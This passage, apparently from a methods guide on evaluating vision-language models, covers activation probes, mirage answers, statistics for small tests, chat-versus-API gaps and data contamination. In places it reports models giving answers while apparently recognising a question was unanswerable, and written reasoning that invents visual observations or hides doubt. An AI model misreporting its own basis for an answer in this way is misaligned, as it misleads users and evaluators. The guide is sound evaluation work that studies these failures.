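The researchers tested five small open models on 2,839 captions. For four of the models, they looked at cases where the model had guessed wrongly from the caption alone, and compared those where it corrected itself after receiving the picture with those where it kept its wrong word. The models did better on the corrected cases by an average of 9.8 points at the first stage, 10.7 at the second and 33.7 at the third.

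A tendency to answer "yes" would affect both kinds of cases, so the large gap at the third stage is better evidence than the low scores there. The gap suggests that these models often find the right object but fail to rule out the wrong one.

The researchers also measured how strongly the caption favoured the wrong word:

prior = P(wrong word | caption) / [P(wrong word | caption) + P(right word | caption)]

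If a model gives "volleyball" a probability of 0.60 and "soccer" 0.01, the prior is 0.98. Even when the prior was 0.99 or more, models that had passed the first three stages filled in the right word 90–96% of the time, compared with 93–98% for weaker priors. So, at least in this task, a strong prior rarely led a model to the wrong word once it had fully worked out the picture.

The researchers collected 500 pairs of captions, 100 per model, in which a small rewording weakened the prior, such as changing "holding up to her" to "holding in front of her". These changes could alter the final word even though the model's answers about the picture stayed the same. Because the researchers selected the pairs, the results show that the effect exists but not how common it is.

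### Giving the model a way to report a problem

A model may detect that a question can't be answered and still give an answer. The sign of this is a large difference in performance between question formats. In He and Chen's study, models rarely declined unanswerable questions but usually recognised them when asked whether they were answerable.

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) found the same pattern with 1,404 pairs of simulated physics videos. One video in each pair shows the outcome, such as where a ball lands. In the other, a wall hides the outcome or the video ends too early to show it. Some further questions were impossible to answer, whatever the video showed. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer 30% of the unanswerable questions. When told to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, it declined to answer 83%.

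Gemini refused only 4.2% of the answerable questions, up from 1.5%, so it was distinguishing them from the unanswerable ones. Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, improved from 43% to 76% on the unanswerable questions, but it also refused 25.6% of the answerable ones, up from 2.8%.

### Comparing probabilities

Lan and colleagues found that masking objects can change an answer's probability without changing the answer. If the interface doesn't provide probabilities, the tester can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer appears.

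Hong and Quan compared photographs with black images, which shows whether a picture affects the answer but not whether the relevant detail does. Ding and colleagues found that replacing altered pictures with grey ones changed 94.6% of Qwen's answers, but this doesn't mean that Qwen had used the altered detail. It gave the familiar count for 75.9% of the questions with the altered picture and for only 16.6% without an image. The picture itself triggered the expectation, since a model has to recognise a pig before it can assume that the pig has four legs. A matched picture of an ordinary pig is therefore a better comparison than a blank.

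### Reading a detail out of the model

On an open model, a tester can examine the activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those numbers. For five-legged dogs, it could have the form

P(five legs) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are weights that the tester fits on labelled pictures, and σ turns the sum into a probability. If the probe works on new pictures, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two cases.

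Even if a probe can predict the right answer, that doesn't prove that the information came from the picture or that the model used it. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another. They trained probes to predict the right answer, where chance accuracy is 50%, then replaced the pictures with grey ones.

| Direction | Probe accuracy | Model's accuracy with the picture | Model's accuracy with a grey image |
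|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| In front or behind | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The probe worked best for above and below, where the model did no better with the picture than without it. Amplifying the activations linked to that direction raised the model's accuracy by about 21 points with the picture and about 19 points with a grey image, so the gain is weak evidence of hidden visual knowledge.

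Liao and colleagues attribute this to a preference for "above". That preference can't fully explain the result, because always answering "above" would score 50% when both answers count equally, and the model scored 70% on that measure with grey images. It could probably guess some answers from the objects' names. Testers should therefore also run the probe on blank images. For front and back, the model seems to reverse what the picture shows, since it did worse with the picture than without it.

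A probe that reads only the visual tokens before the question can't pick up information from the question's wording. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, used such a probe on questions about the colour, material and shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. They estimate that the evidence was present in these tokens for 84.4% of the errors by LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% of those by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. After allowing for mistakes by the probe, their lower bounds are 77.5% and 61.0%. Increasing the model's attention to the object corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it hadn't, which suggests that the probe was detecting something the model could use.

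A gap between probe and answer can also come from a simple response bias, such as a bias toward the first option. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) points out that if correcting for such a bias closes the gap, the gap isn't evidence of a deeper failure.

To show that a model uses certain activations, a tester has to change them and see whether the answer changes. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues did this in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), using pictures of things in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. They replaced activations at one layer with those from a picture of an ordinary banana. In nine open models, 60–84% of the answers switched from the pictured colour to the usual one. In most models, replacing only the image tokens' activations had nearly the same effect, while replacing only the text tokens' activations did almost nothing. Agate found that both readings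 of ambiguous figures were active inside a model, but showing that they affected the captions required a similar intervention.

### Mirages when the picture is present

*Mirage Probes* used linear probes to investigate whether a model that has a picture can still answer as if it had none. The paper called a reply mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the picture, and non-mirage if the model responded that it couldn't answer without the picture.

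The researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times to keep the probe from relying on the topic. When one wording produced a mirage-like reply and another produced a non-mirage reply, the two replies formed a pair with the same picture and nearly the same question. The researchers also trained a text-only classifier on the replies to check whether the label could be predicted from their words alone. The table shows results for the paired examples, where chance is 50%.

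| Model | Method | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | Linear probe | 75.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| | Text-only classifier | 61.9% | 57.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Linear probe | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| | Text-only classifier | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% |

On the paired examples, the probe always beat the text-only classifier, but on some benchmarks by only one to three points. On the larger set of unpaired examples, the text-only classifier beat the probe on all three benchmarks, which shows why the pairs were necessary.

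Another probe used the difference between the model's activations with and without the picture, and reached 97.4% on VQA-RAD. But the label depends on how the model replied without the picture, so the probe may largely be detecting whether the model objected to the missing picture.

The researchers suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In a "textual bias" mirage, the model answers from the words alone. In a "spurious image" mirage, it forms internal representations of a picture that isn't there and answers from those. They measured how much the question text helps with

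PHI = log P(right answer | question) − log P(right answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, PHI averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the question made the right answer less likely. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the mirage-like cases on VQA-RAD as needing the picture, compared with 58% and 50% on the other two benchmarks. The researchers conclude that mirages on VQA-RAD mostly involve spurious images. If so, removing guessable questions from a benchmark would not deal with these mirages.

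This evidence is indirect. Probes did no better when the researchers trained them separately on questions that seemed to need a picture and questions that didn't, although two distinct mechanisms might have produced an improvement. They call the division a hypothesis, and nobody has yet tested it by changing the activations.

### Perception failure or utilization failure

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, distinguish a perception failure, in which the evidence is degraded before the model forms an answer, from a utilization failure, in which the evidence is there but the model doesn't use it reliably. To test for perception failures in three small open models, they gave an image generator only the image tokens from each model's last layer and had it redraw the pictures. The generator had been trained on ordinary photographs, so any extra legs it drew would probably have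 come from the tokens.

Two people then counted the legs in the redrawn animals. The animals had the altered number of legs in 93.4% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 97.8% for both Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, although all three models scored near zero when asked to count. This is strong evidence against a perception failure for these pictures. It also shows why the wrong boxes in Ding and colleagues' study can't establish whether perception failed, although the two studies tested different models.

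For the second kind of failure, Li and colleagues built WhatIfVis, a set of 3,049 altered pictures. Models get each question twice, once with instructions to consider only the image and once with instructions to ignore it. A model gets credit only if it prefers the right answer both times, so one that always follows the picture or always follows its expectations scores zero.

Six open models averaged 14.7%. Further training on one type of question raised the average to 52.7%. Shifting the activations along a single learned direction, with no instruction in the prompt, raised it to 37.7%, while shifting them along a random direction gave 5.9%. The models followed the evidence 45.7% of the time when it was a picture and 73.9% when it was a sentence such as "The horse has 5 legs." Part of that gap is expected because the sentence states the answer outright.

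Half of the task is to ignore the picture, so the pair score measures a model's ability to do that as well as its ability to see. Li and colleagues' conclusion also applies only to coarse features such as colour, size and number. The V\* results show that models can still miss small details when the resolution is too low.

### What a written explanation can't establish

The reasoning a model writes before it answers can be an unreliable record of what it saw. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step lowered its accuracy on Ding and colleagues' edited photographs from 84.1% to 79.7%. In most of the answers that became wrong, the reasoning described the removed object as present. In one case, the model inferred a horse from the presence of a mounted police officer.

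Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 unsupported answers from each of six models, and 87–99% of them included invented visual observations. In 24% of the cases from the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL, the written reasoning contained doubt, but the model still gave an answer. Written reasoning can therefore show doubt that the answer leaves out, but it can't prove that the model used the image.

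*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a better use for explanations, which is to edit the features an explanation cites and ask the question again. If a model says it counted four paws on the grass, the tester can remove one paw. If the model still counts four, its explanation was not a reliable account of the picture.

### A worked diagnosis

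Suppose an open model is shown a picture of a five-legged dog and says the dog has four legs. The picture is 560×560 pixels, and the model reads it in 28×28-pixel patches. The results below are made up.

1. **Tokens.** The request uses 430 input tokens with the picture and 30 without it. The difference is 400, or 20 × 20, so a picture of the right size arrived.
2. **Size.** The tester doubles the picture's width and height, and the model still answers "four" in 19 of 20 conversations. It correctly counts five plain bars as wide and as closely spaced as the legs. Poor acuity is now an unlikely cause.
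3. **Description.** The model describes "a brown dog on a lawn". Asked to box each leg, it draws five boxes, all in the right places. For a control picture with a stick added to the lawn, it draws four. The fifth leg has survived encoding.
4. **Formats.** The model still answers "four" when the options are "four", "five", "six" and "cannot tell". Asked whether the number of legs is normal or unusual, it answers "normal" in 17 of 20 conversations. There is little sign that it registered a problem and kept quiet about it.
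5. **Probabilities.** The probability of "four" is 99% for the control picture and 85% for the five-legged dog. The extra leg has an effect, but not enough to change the answer. When the tester supplies the model's own boxes before the question, it answers "five" in 16 of 20 conversations.
6. **Activations.** A probe trained on other animals detects the extra leg. With the boxes supplied, replacing the image-token activations with those from the control picture changes "five" back to "four", so the model can use this information.

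The most likely cause is that the model's expectation about dogs outweighed the fifth leg.

With a closed model, the tester would have to stop after the fifth step, or after the fourth if the interface gave no probabilities and repeated questions were too expensive. The conclusion would then be less certain. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), for example, GPT-5 counted correctly in 15.1% of altered pictures and gave the usual count in 84.5%. Those figures don't show whether the altered detail was lost or was outweighed by the model's expectation.

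## Why one example proves little, and how many trials are enough

One example can refute a claim that something always or never happens. If a model counts four legs on a dog that clearly has five, it doesn't always count legs correctly. If it describes a kitchen when the user attached no image, the claim that it never invents images is false. But neither example shows how often the model fails, which could be half the time or once in a thousand trials.

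A correct answer refutes even less, because luck can produce it.

### How much a single trial counts

The weight of an answer depends on how likely that answer is under each explanation. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

ratio = P(answer | model sees the detail) / P(answer | rival explanation)

The table assumes that a model that sees the detail is right 90% of the time.

| Question | Rival explanation | Chance of a correct answer under the rival | Ratio for one correct answer |
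|---|---|---|---|
| Do the circles touch? (a coin toss decides) | Guessing | 50% | 1.8 |
| Which of eight random colours is this? | Guessing | 12.5% | 7.2 |
| Which random four-digit number is in the picture? | Guessing | 0.01% | 9,000 |
| How many legs does this ordinary dog have? | Giving the usual answer | 100% | 0.9 |
| How many legs does this five-legged dog have? | Giving the usual answer, with 1% slips to "five" | 1% | 90 |

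If the trials are independent, their ratios multiply. Ten correct yes-or-no answers favour seeing over guessing by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357 to 1, and three correct colour answers favour it by about 373 to 1. A wrong yes-or-no answer has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.5, which favours guessing by 5 to 1, so nine right answers and one wrong one favour seeing by about 40 to 1.

The question about the ordinary dog has a ratio below 1, so a correct answer is no evidence that the system perceives the image, and repeating the test with a thousand ordinary dogs wouldn't help. A tester with little time should therefore improve the question before adding trials.

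A large ratio is evidence only against the rival explanation used to calculate it. If a model reads a four-digit number correctly, it almost certainly didn't guess, but it may have found the number in the file name. Even if it did read the number from the image, one success doesn't show how reliably it reads numbers.

### What a clean record leaves open

A model with a failure rate f passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record still allows with 95% confidence:

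highest failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 trials or more, 3/n is a good approximation. The last column of the table shows the Wilson interval for a score of 90%, which is the range of true accuracies that fits that score.

| Trials | Highest failure rate after no failures | 95% interval for a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | – |
| 10 | 26% | 60–98% |
| 20 | 14% | 70–97% |
| 100 | 3% | 83–94% |
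| 300 | 1% | 86–93% |

A model that fails almost half the time can still give five correct answers in a row. Twenty trials are enough to tell a good model from one that guesses, but claiming a failure rate below 1% requires about 300 trials without a failure.

The most common formula for error bars, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions, is unreliable on small tests. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, p(1 − p) is zero, so the formula gives an accuracy of exactly 100% with no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the formula's intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%, and smaller tests did worse. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson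 interval runs from 84% to 100%.

### Why repeats of one image are not new images

Suppose a tester asks about one picture 100 times and the model is right 90 times. The result is a good estimate of the model's accuracy on that picture, but it is weak evidence about other pictures, because this one may be unusually easy.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Applied to images, his formula is

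variance of the average score = (V + W/K) / n

Here n is the number of images and K is the number of answers per image. V measures how much the model's accuracy differs from image to image, and W measures how much its answers to the same image vary. Collecting more answers per image shrinks only W/K. In one of Miller's examples, accuracy on single questions is spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. The standard error, a typical size for the error in the average, is the square root of the variance.

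| How the tester spends 100 answers | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 images, one answer each | 5 points |
| 10 images, ten answers each | 10 points |
| 1 image, 100 answers | 29 points |

In this example, 100 answers about one image are worth about as much as one answer each about three images.

Repeating the same questions can make a result look more precise than it is. *Performance of 5 AI Models on United States Medical Licensing Examination* (2026) tested chatbots on 23 image questions three times and found no substantial change between rounds. Grok got 21 of the 23 right, which gives an interval of 73–98%. Counting the three rounds as 69 separate results would narrow the interval to about 82–96%, even though the test still had only 23 questions.

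Images that are nearly alike cause a milder version of this problem. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues' two-circle test has 768 pictures, covering every combination of 16 distances, four diameters, four directions and three image sizes, but all the circles have the same two colours. When they changed the colours to red and black, GPT-4o's score rose from 76% to 87%. They describe the effect of colour as minimal, but the rise is about seven times the standard error for 768 independent pictures. Direction mattered more. In the largest pictures, GPT-4o scored 91% with one circle above the other and 71% with the circles placed diagonally, so a tester who drew only vertical pairs would have overrated it.

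Several questions about the same photograph should also be analyzed as a group. Miller found that error bars that account for such groups can be three times as wide as those that ignore them.

Repeating a question still helps show whether a wrong answer was a slip or a stable error. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, is not a substitute for repeating the question. Miller advises against lowering it to reduce noise, because that can change the model's average score and make its results vary more from question to question.

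### Four correct answers on a forum

In *Potential Flaw in ChatGPT's Image Processing Capabilities*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes uploading unrelated pictures and asking "What's this?" ChatGPT correctly identified a cat, raw chicken, a car accident and a food delivery man. The user concluded that ChatGPT either sees images and denies it, or stores details from them by accident.

The first half of the reasoning is sound, because four trials were more than enough to show that the pictures affected the answers. The user had also asked ChatGPT to predict the next picture before uploading it, which works as a no-image test, and those predictions were only plausible guesses. If a blind guess names such a picture one time in 100, and a system that sees the picture names it 90 times in 100, four correct answers favour seeing over guessing by 90⁴ to 1, or about 66 million to 1.

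The pictures of cats and chickens don't show that ChatGPT was hiding anything. The post leaves out the ordinary explanation, which is that the application passed them to a model that accepts images. If ChatGPT did deny being able to see them, it may just have been wrong. More pictures like these couldn't show whether it was hiding its ability or misdescribing itself, because it would name them correctly in either case.

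The user also writes that ChatGPT never guessed wrong. Four successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 53%, and all four pictures were recognisable from the gist.

### One television frame and two invented scenes

The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, gave an unnamed model the prompt "Describe this image." The model described a field of golden wheat the first time and a tabby cat on a windowsill the second. This short account makes it sound as if the model was inventing scenes for a blank file.

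GDELT Project's *The Limitations Of Multimodal Large Language Models* explains that the input was a real frame from Russian television with a protest sign in it. Of the model's seven descriptions, one was of the wheat field, three were of the cat, and three quoted the slogan on the sign but also included people and flags that weren't in the frame. A model is very unlikely to guess a slogan, so the picture must have reached it in at least three of the runs. In the other four, the picture may not have reached the model, or the model may have failed to use it, and the descriptions alone can't show which.

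A tester who saw only the first run would have concluded that the model was blind, or, from only the third, that it reads signs but embellishes. Even with all seven runs, the 95% interval for how often it mentions the slogan is 16–75%, and this applies only to one frame and one prompt. The three cat descriptions were also nearly identical in wording. If the runs shared a conversation, they weren't independent, and the interval should be wider.

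With two other prompts, one asking for a caption and one for a description for a visually impaired person, the model quoted the slogan five times out of five. The wording may have helped, but even if it made no difference, results like these would occur about 7% of the time.

The test dates from 2023, judging by GDELT Project's *More Experiments In Image Describing Coming Soon* (2024), so its result isn't evidence about current models. The result didn't hold for every model in the next generation. In GDELT Project's *Using GPT-4 And Gemini 1.5 Pro To Analyze Imagen 2 Images*, Gemini 1.5 Pro, but not GPT-4, often described unrelated pictures when shown two generated faces.

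### Six photographs and a claim about geolocation

In 2025, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's o3 had named the exact California beach in one of her photographs. The blogger Scott Alexander then ran his own test, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*. One picture came from Google Street View, and the rest were his own unpublished photographs. Only one was taken within a thousand miles of his home. He removed the metadata by pasting screenshots of the pictures into a paint program and saving them again. He also flipped them horizontally, which makes them harder to match to Street View.

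| Picture | o3's first answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Empty plain on the Texas–New Mexico border | Llano Estacado | Right region, about 110 miles off when asked for a spot |
| Rocks and a home-made flag in Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, within 8 km | Right |
| Dorm room in California | Ohio State University, as a typical example | Wrong |
| Close-up of a lawn in Michigan | Pacific Northwest | Wrong |
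| Brown water of the Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges | Wrong, with the Mekong as its fourth guess |
| The Michigan house with that lawn | Richfield, Minnesota | Wrong |

The precautions make hidden metadata an unlikely explanation for the two good answers. Alexander concluded that Piper's experience was "neither cheating nor coincidence". That is reasonable if it means that o3 can sometimes work out where a photograph was taken from very little visual detail. The six pictures can't show how often it succeeds, partly because he chose each one to be harder than the last and in response to earlier results.

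How much the Nepal answer proves depends on what a good guesser would say. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, a reader objected that anyone shown a flag among high rocks might guess the area around Mount Everest. If one in 20 such photographs comes from there, that guess is right 5% of the time, and a correct answer favours real recognition over guessing by at most 18 to 1. Alexander responded by testing more pictures, which is the best way to answer the objection. o3 correctly placed one on Mount Fuji. It got a second mountain wrong, and when given the whole photograph, it named the right mountain only as its third guess.

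Other readers' results were mixed. One reported that o3 mistook a landscape in Kyrgyzstan for one in Colorado, more than 6,000 km away. Another reported that it was often thousands of kilometres off on streets in Siberia. The most careful reader, Disordered Fermion, used Alexander's prompt on ten photographs, each in a separate session and with the metadata removed. Four answers were within about 3 km, and the other six were between 230 and 10,500 km off. One of those six placed an Illinois scene in Japan. The median error was about 255 km, compared with 83 km in the later test of 200 photographs, but ten photographs are too few to show that the two sets really differ.

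Fermion noticed that o3 did best at tourist sites, and Alexander found that this fitted the other reports. The pattern is plausible because people publish more photographs of such places. But readers found it by looking through finished results, which usually contain some pattern. To test it, someone would have to sort new photographs into tourist sites and other places before showing them to the model.

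### Striking cases and helpful follow-ups

People tend to share the most surprising answers. If a model has a 2% chance of giving an astonishingly accurate answer and 100 people each try once, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will get such an answer. According to Astral Codex Ten, Trevor Rainbolt, a well-known GeoGuessr player, said that one of his own guesses was mostly luck and would look like cheating out of context.

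Company demonstrations raise the same doubt. The GDELT Project tested a model on a bar chart connected with OpenAI's demonstrations of GPT-4, and the model correctly added two values from the chart. On a similar chart about corn, it gave a wrong total in all four trials. The GDELT Project asks whether the first chart was memorised or picked because it suited such models. One chart of each kind isn't enough to tell. In two of the four failures, the model read the requested values correctly but added them wrongly, so not every failure was one of perception.

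Testers also select results without meaning to. They may reword a prompt until the model fails, or stop as soon as the score looks interesting. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends adjusting prompts on one set of questions and reporting results only from another (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). For a home-made test, five practice pictures and 50 new ones would be enough.

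Follow-up questions can give away the answer. "Are you sure?" suggests that the first answer was wrong, and "Look at the legs again" also shows where the mistake is. On a yes-or-no question, a model can end up right every time just by reversing its answer whenever the tester objects. Only the first answer should count, unless the tester asks the same follow-up after both right and wrong answers.

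Alexander's Mekong picture shows how subtle a hint can be. o3 had ranked the Mekong low partly because dams have recently made the river less brown. He then started a new session and added that the photograph was from 2008. This time o3's first guess was the Mekong, although it chose a spot over a thousand miles from the correct one. The date was true, but he added it because he knew which river it was. To find out whether the date helped o3 read the picture, he would have to add the same date to photographs of other brown rivers and check that o3 didn't move those to the Mekong too.

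### Hidden tools and web search

A chat application can do more than pass a picture to a model. In *Why Do Vision Models Count Correctly in UI But Not Via API?*, a developer reports that ChatGPT consistently counted 28 coins in a photograph, while OpenAI's models gave 25, 30 or 35 through the API. Another user suspected that the application was using an extra tool. It may also have sent the picture at a different resolution. Neither explanation is confirmed in the thread, and a single photograph can't show that the application counts well in general.

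Tool use is a more likely explanation in *The performance difference between ChatGPT4o and gpt4o api*, where the task was to find which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The prompt told the model to load the image files, turn them into arrays of numbers and count the white pixels. ChatGPT could do that by running Python, but the model can't run Python through a plain API request. ChatGPT's correct answers may therefore have come from measuring the lines with code, which doesn't test whether the model perceives their lengths.

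Web search raises a similar problem with published photographs. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* (2025) describes a test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked seven chatbots for the location, date and source of ten news photographs. A human fact-checker could find the answers through a reverse image search, so a chatbot with web access could be right without working anything out from the scene. That is acceptable in a test of fact-checking, but a test of perception needs unpublished pictures or chatbots without web access.

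### Applications and interfaces that score differently

Even with tools switched off, a chat application and a programming interface can give different results for what seems to be the same model. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts through both to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using nine text benchmarks. They opened a new chat for every question, turned off memory, and submitted the paired requests within seconds of each other. They disabled tools in ChatGPT and Claude. They couldn't disable web search in Gemini, so they told it not to search.

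Scores were 3.4 points higher on average through the programming interface than in chat, and answers were slightly more consistent. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Adding leaked system prompts or changing the sampling and reasoning settings did not reliably remove the gap. The companies don't disclose exactly which version answers in a chat, so part of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models.

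The gap may be a different size for images, which Wang and colleagues didn't test. But Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found in 2024 that some chat products did worse on their shape tasks than the same models did through the programming interface. In the coin and line reports, the chat products did better, possibly because those users had left the tools on. A result from either the chat product or the programming interface is therefore poor evidence about the other.

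### Models that change under the same name

A test also describes a model at a particular time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that companies often update models without announcing it, so a model can change while its name stays the same. Publicly announced updates can also leave the name unchanged. In autumn 2026, for example, GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT became faster, got better at using tools and began to split tasks among several agents, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

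Fortune (2023) reported that GPT-4 correctly identified 17077 as a prime number 97.6% of the time in March 2023 and 2.4% of the time in June. GPT-3.5 went from 7.4% to 86.8%. The models' behaviour changed, but this is weak evidence that GPT-4 got worse at mathematics. The right answer was always "prime", and there were no non-prime numbers as a control, so a model that switched from usually saying "prime" to usually saying "not prime" would show the same drop.

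A tester who sees a change in results should rerun the old pictures and a few controls on the same day. If the API offers a dated version of the model, using it removes one source of change.

### Test images that end up in training data

Once a test is public, later models may train on it. Alexander's photographs are now online next to their locations, so they can't be used as unpublished pictures again. A model that has trained on a famous picture of a five-legged dog may answer "five" from memory, just as it could answer "four" for an ordinary dog.

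Keeping the images private is the simplest protection. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. But outsiders can't check private images. The Tow Center instead published its images, prompts and outputs. A small team can publish a sample of its pictures and the program that draws them, and keep the rest private. If a model does much better on the published sample than on new pictures from the same program, it has probably trained on the sample.

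### Error bars and comparisons between models

Under recent guidance, a score needs a measure of uncertainty. The International Network asks evaluators to report standard errors or intervals, run several trials per question, and calculate beforehand how many questions the test needs. In a January 2026 draft, NIST also asks evaluators not to generalise beyond what a benchmark covers, according to ExecutiveGov.

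Before calculating an interval, the tester has to decide whether the score describes only the questions in the test or all similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Claims about whether a model can count legs concern generalized accuracy, which has wider intervals because the test questions are only a sample. Two models can therefore differ clearly on 50 particular pictures without good evidence that they differ on pictures of that kind.

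Comparing two models takes more pictures than most people expect. With the usual settings, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of pictures per model is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. Telling 90% from 80% takes about 200 pictures, and telling 90% from 85% takes about 680. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. If their scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the number needed. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, calculates intervals and comparisons from a table with one row per question.

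### A reporting checklist

A report on a vision test should let a reader repeat it and judge how far the result extends. *Comparative performance of ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek*, a study of an ultrasound exam, asks for the model's label, the access date, the route (web or programming interface) and any adjustable settings. A fuller list would include:

- **Claim:** what the test was meant to show, and which result would have counted against it, both written down before the first trial.
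- **System:** the model's exact name and version, the provider, the date, the route and the settings.
- **Extras:** whether Python, web search, memory or a system prompt was active.
- **Images:** how many different ones there were, where they came from, how the tester chose them, and whether they were ever online.
- **Questions:** the exact wording, any follow-ups, and whether each trial had a new conversation.
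- **Scoring:** the number of answers per image, the chance level, and the treatment of refusals and empty replies.
- **Controls:** the results without the image and on the control images.
- **Results:** every trial, including the dull ones, with an interval based on the number of different images.
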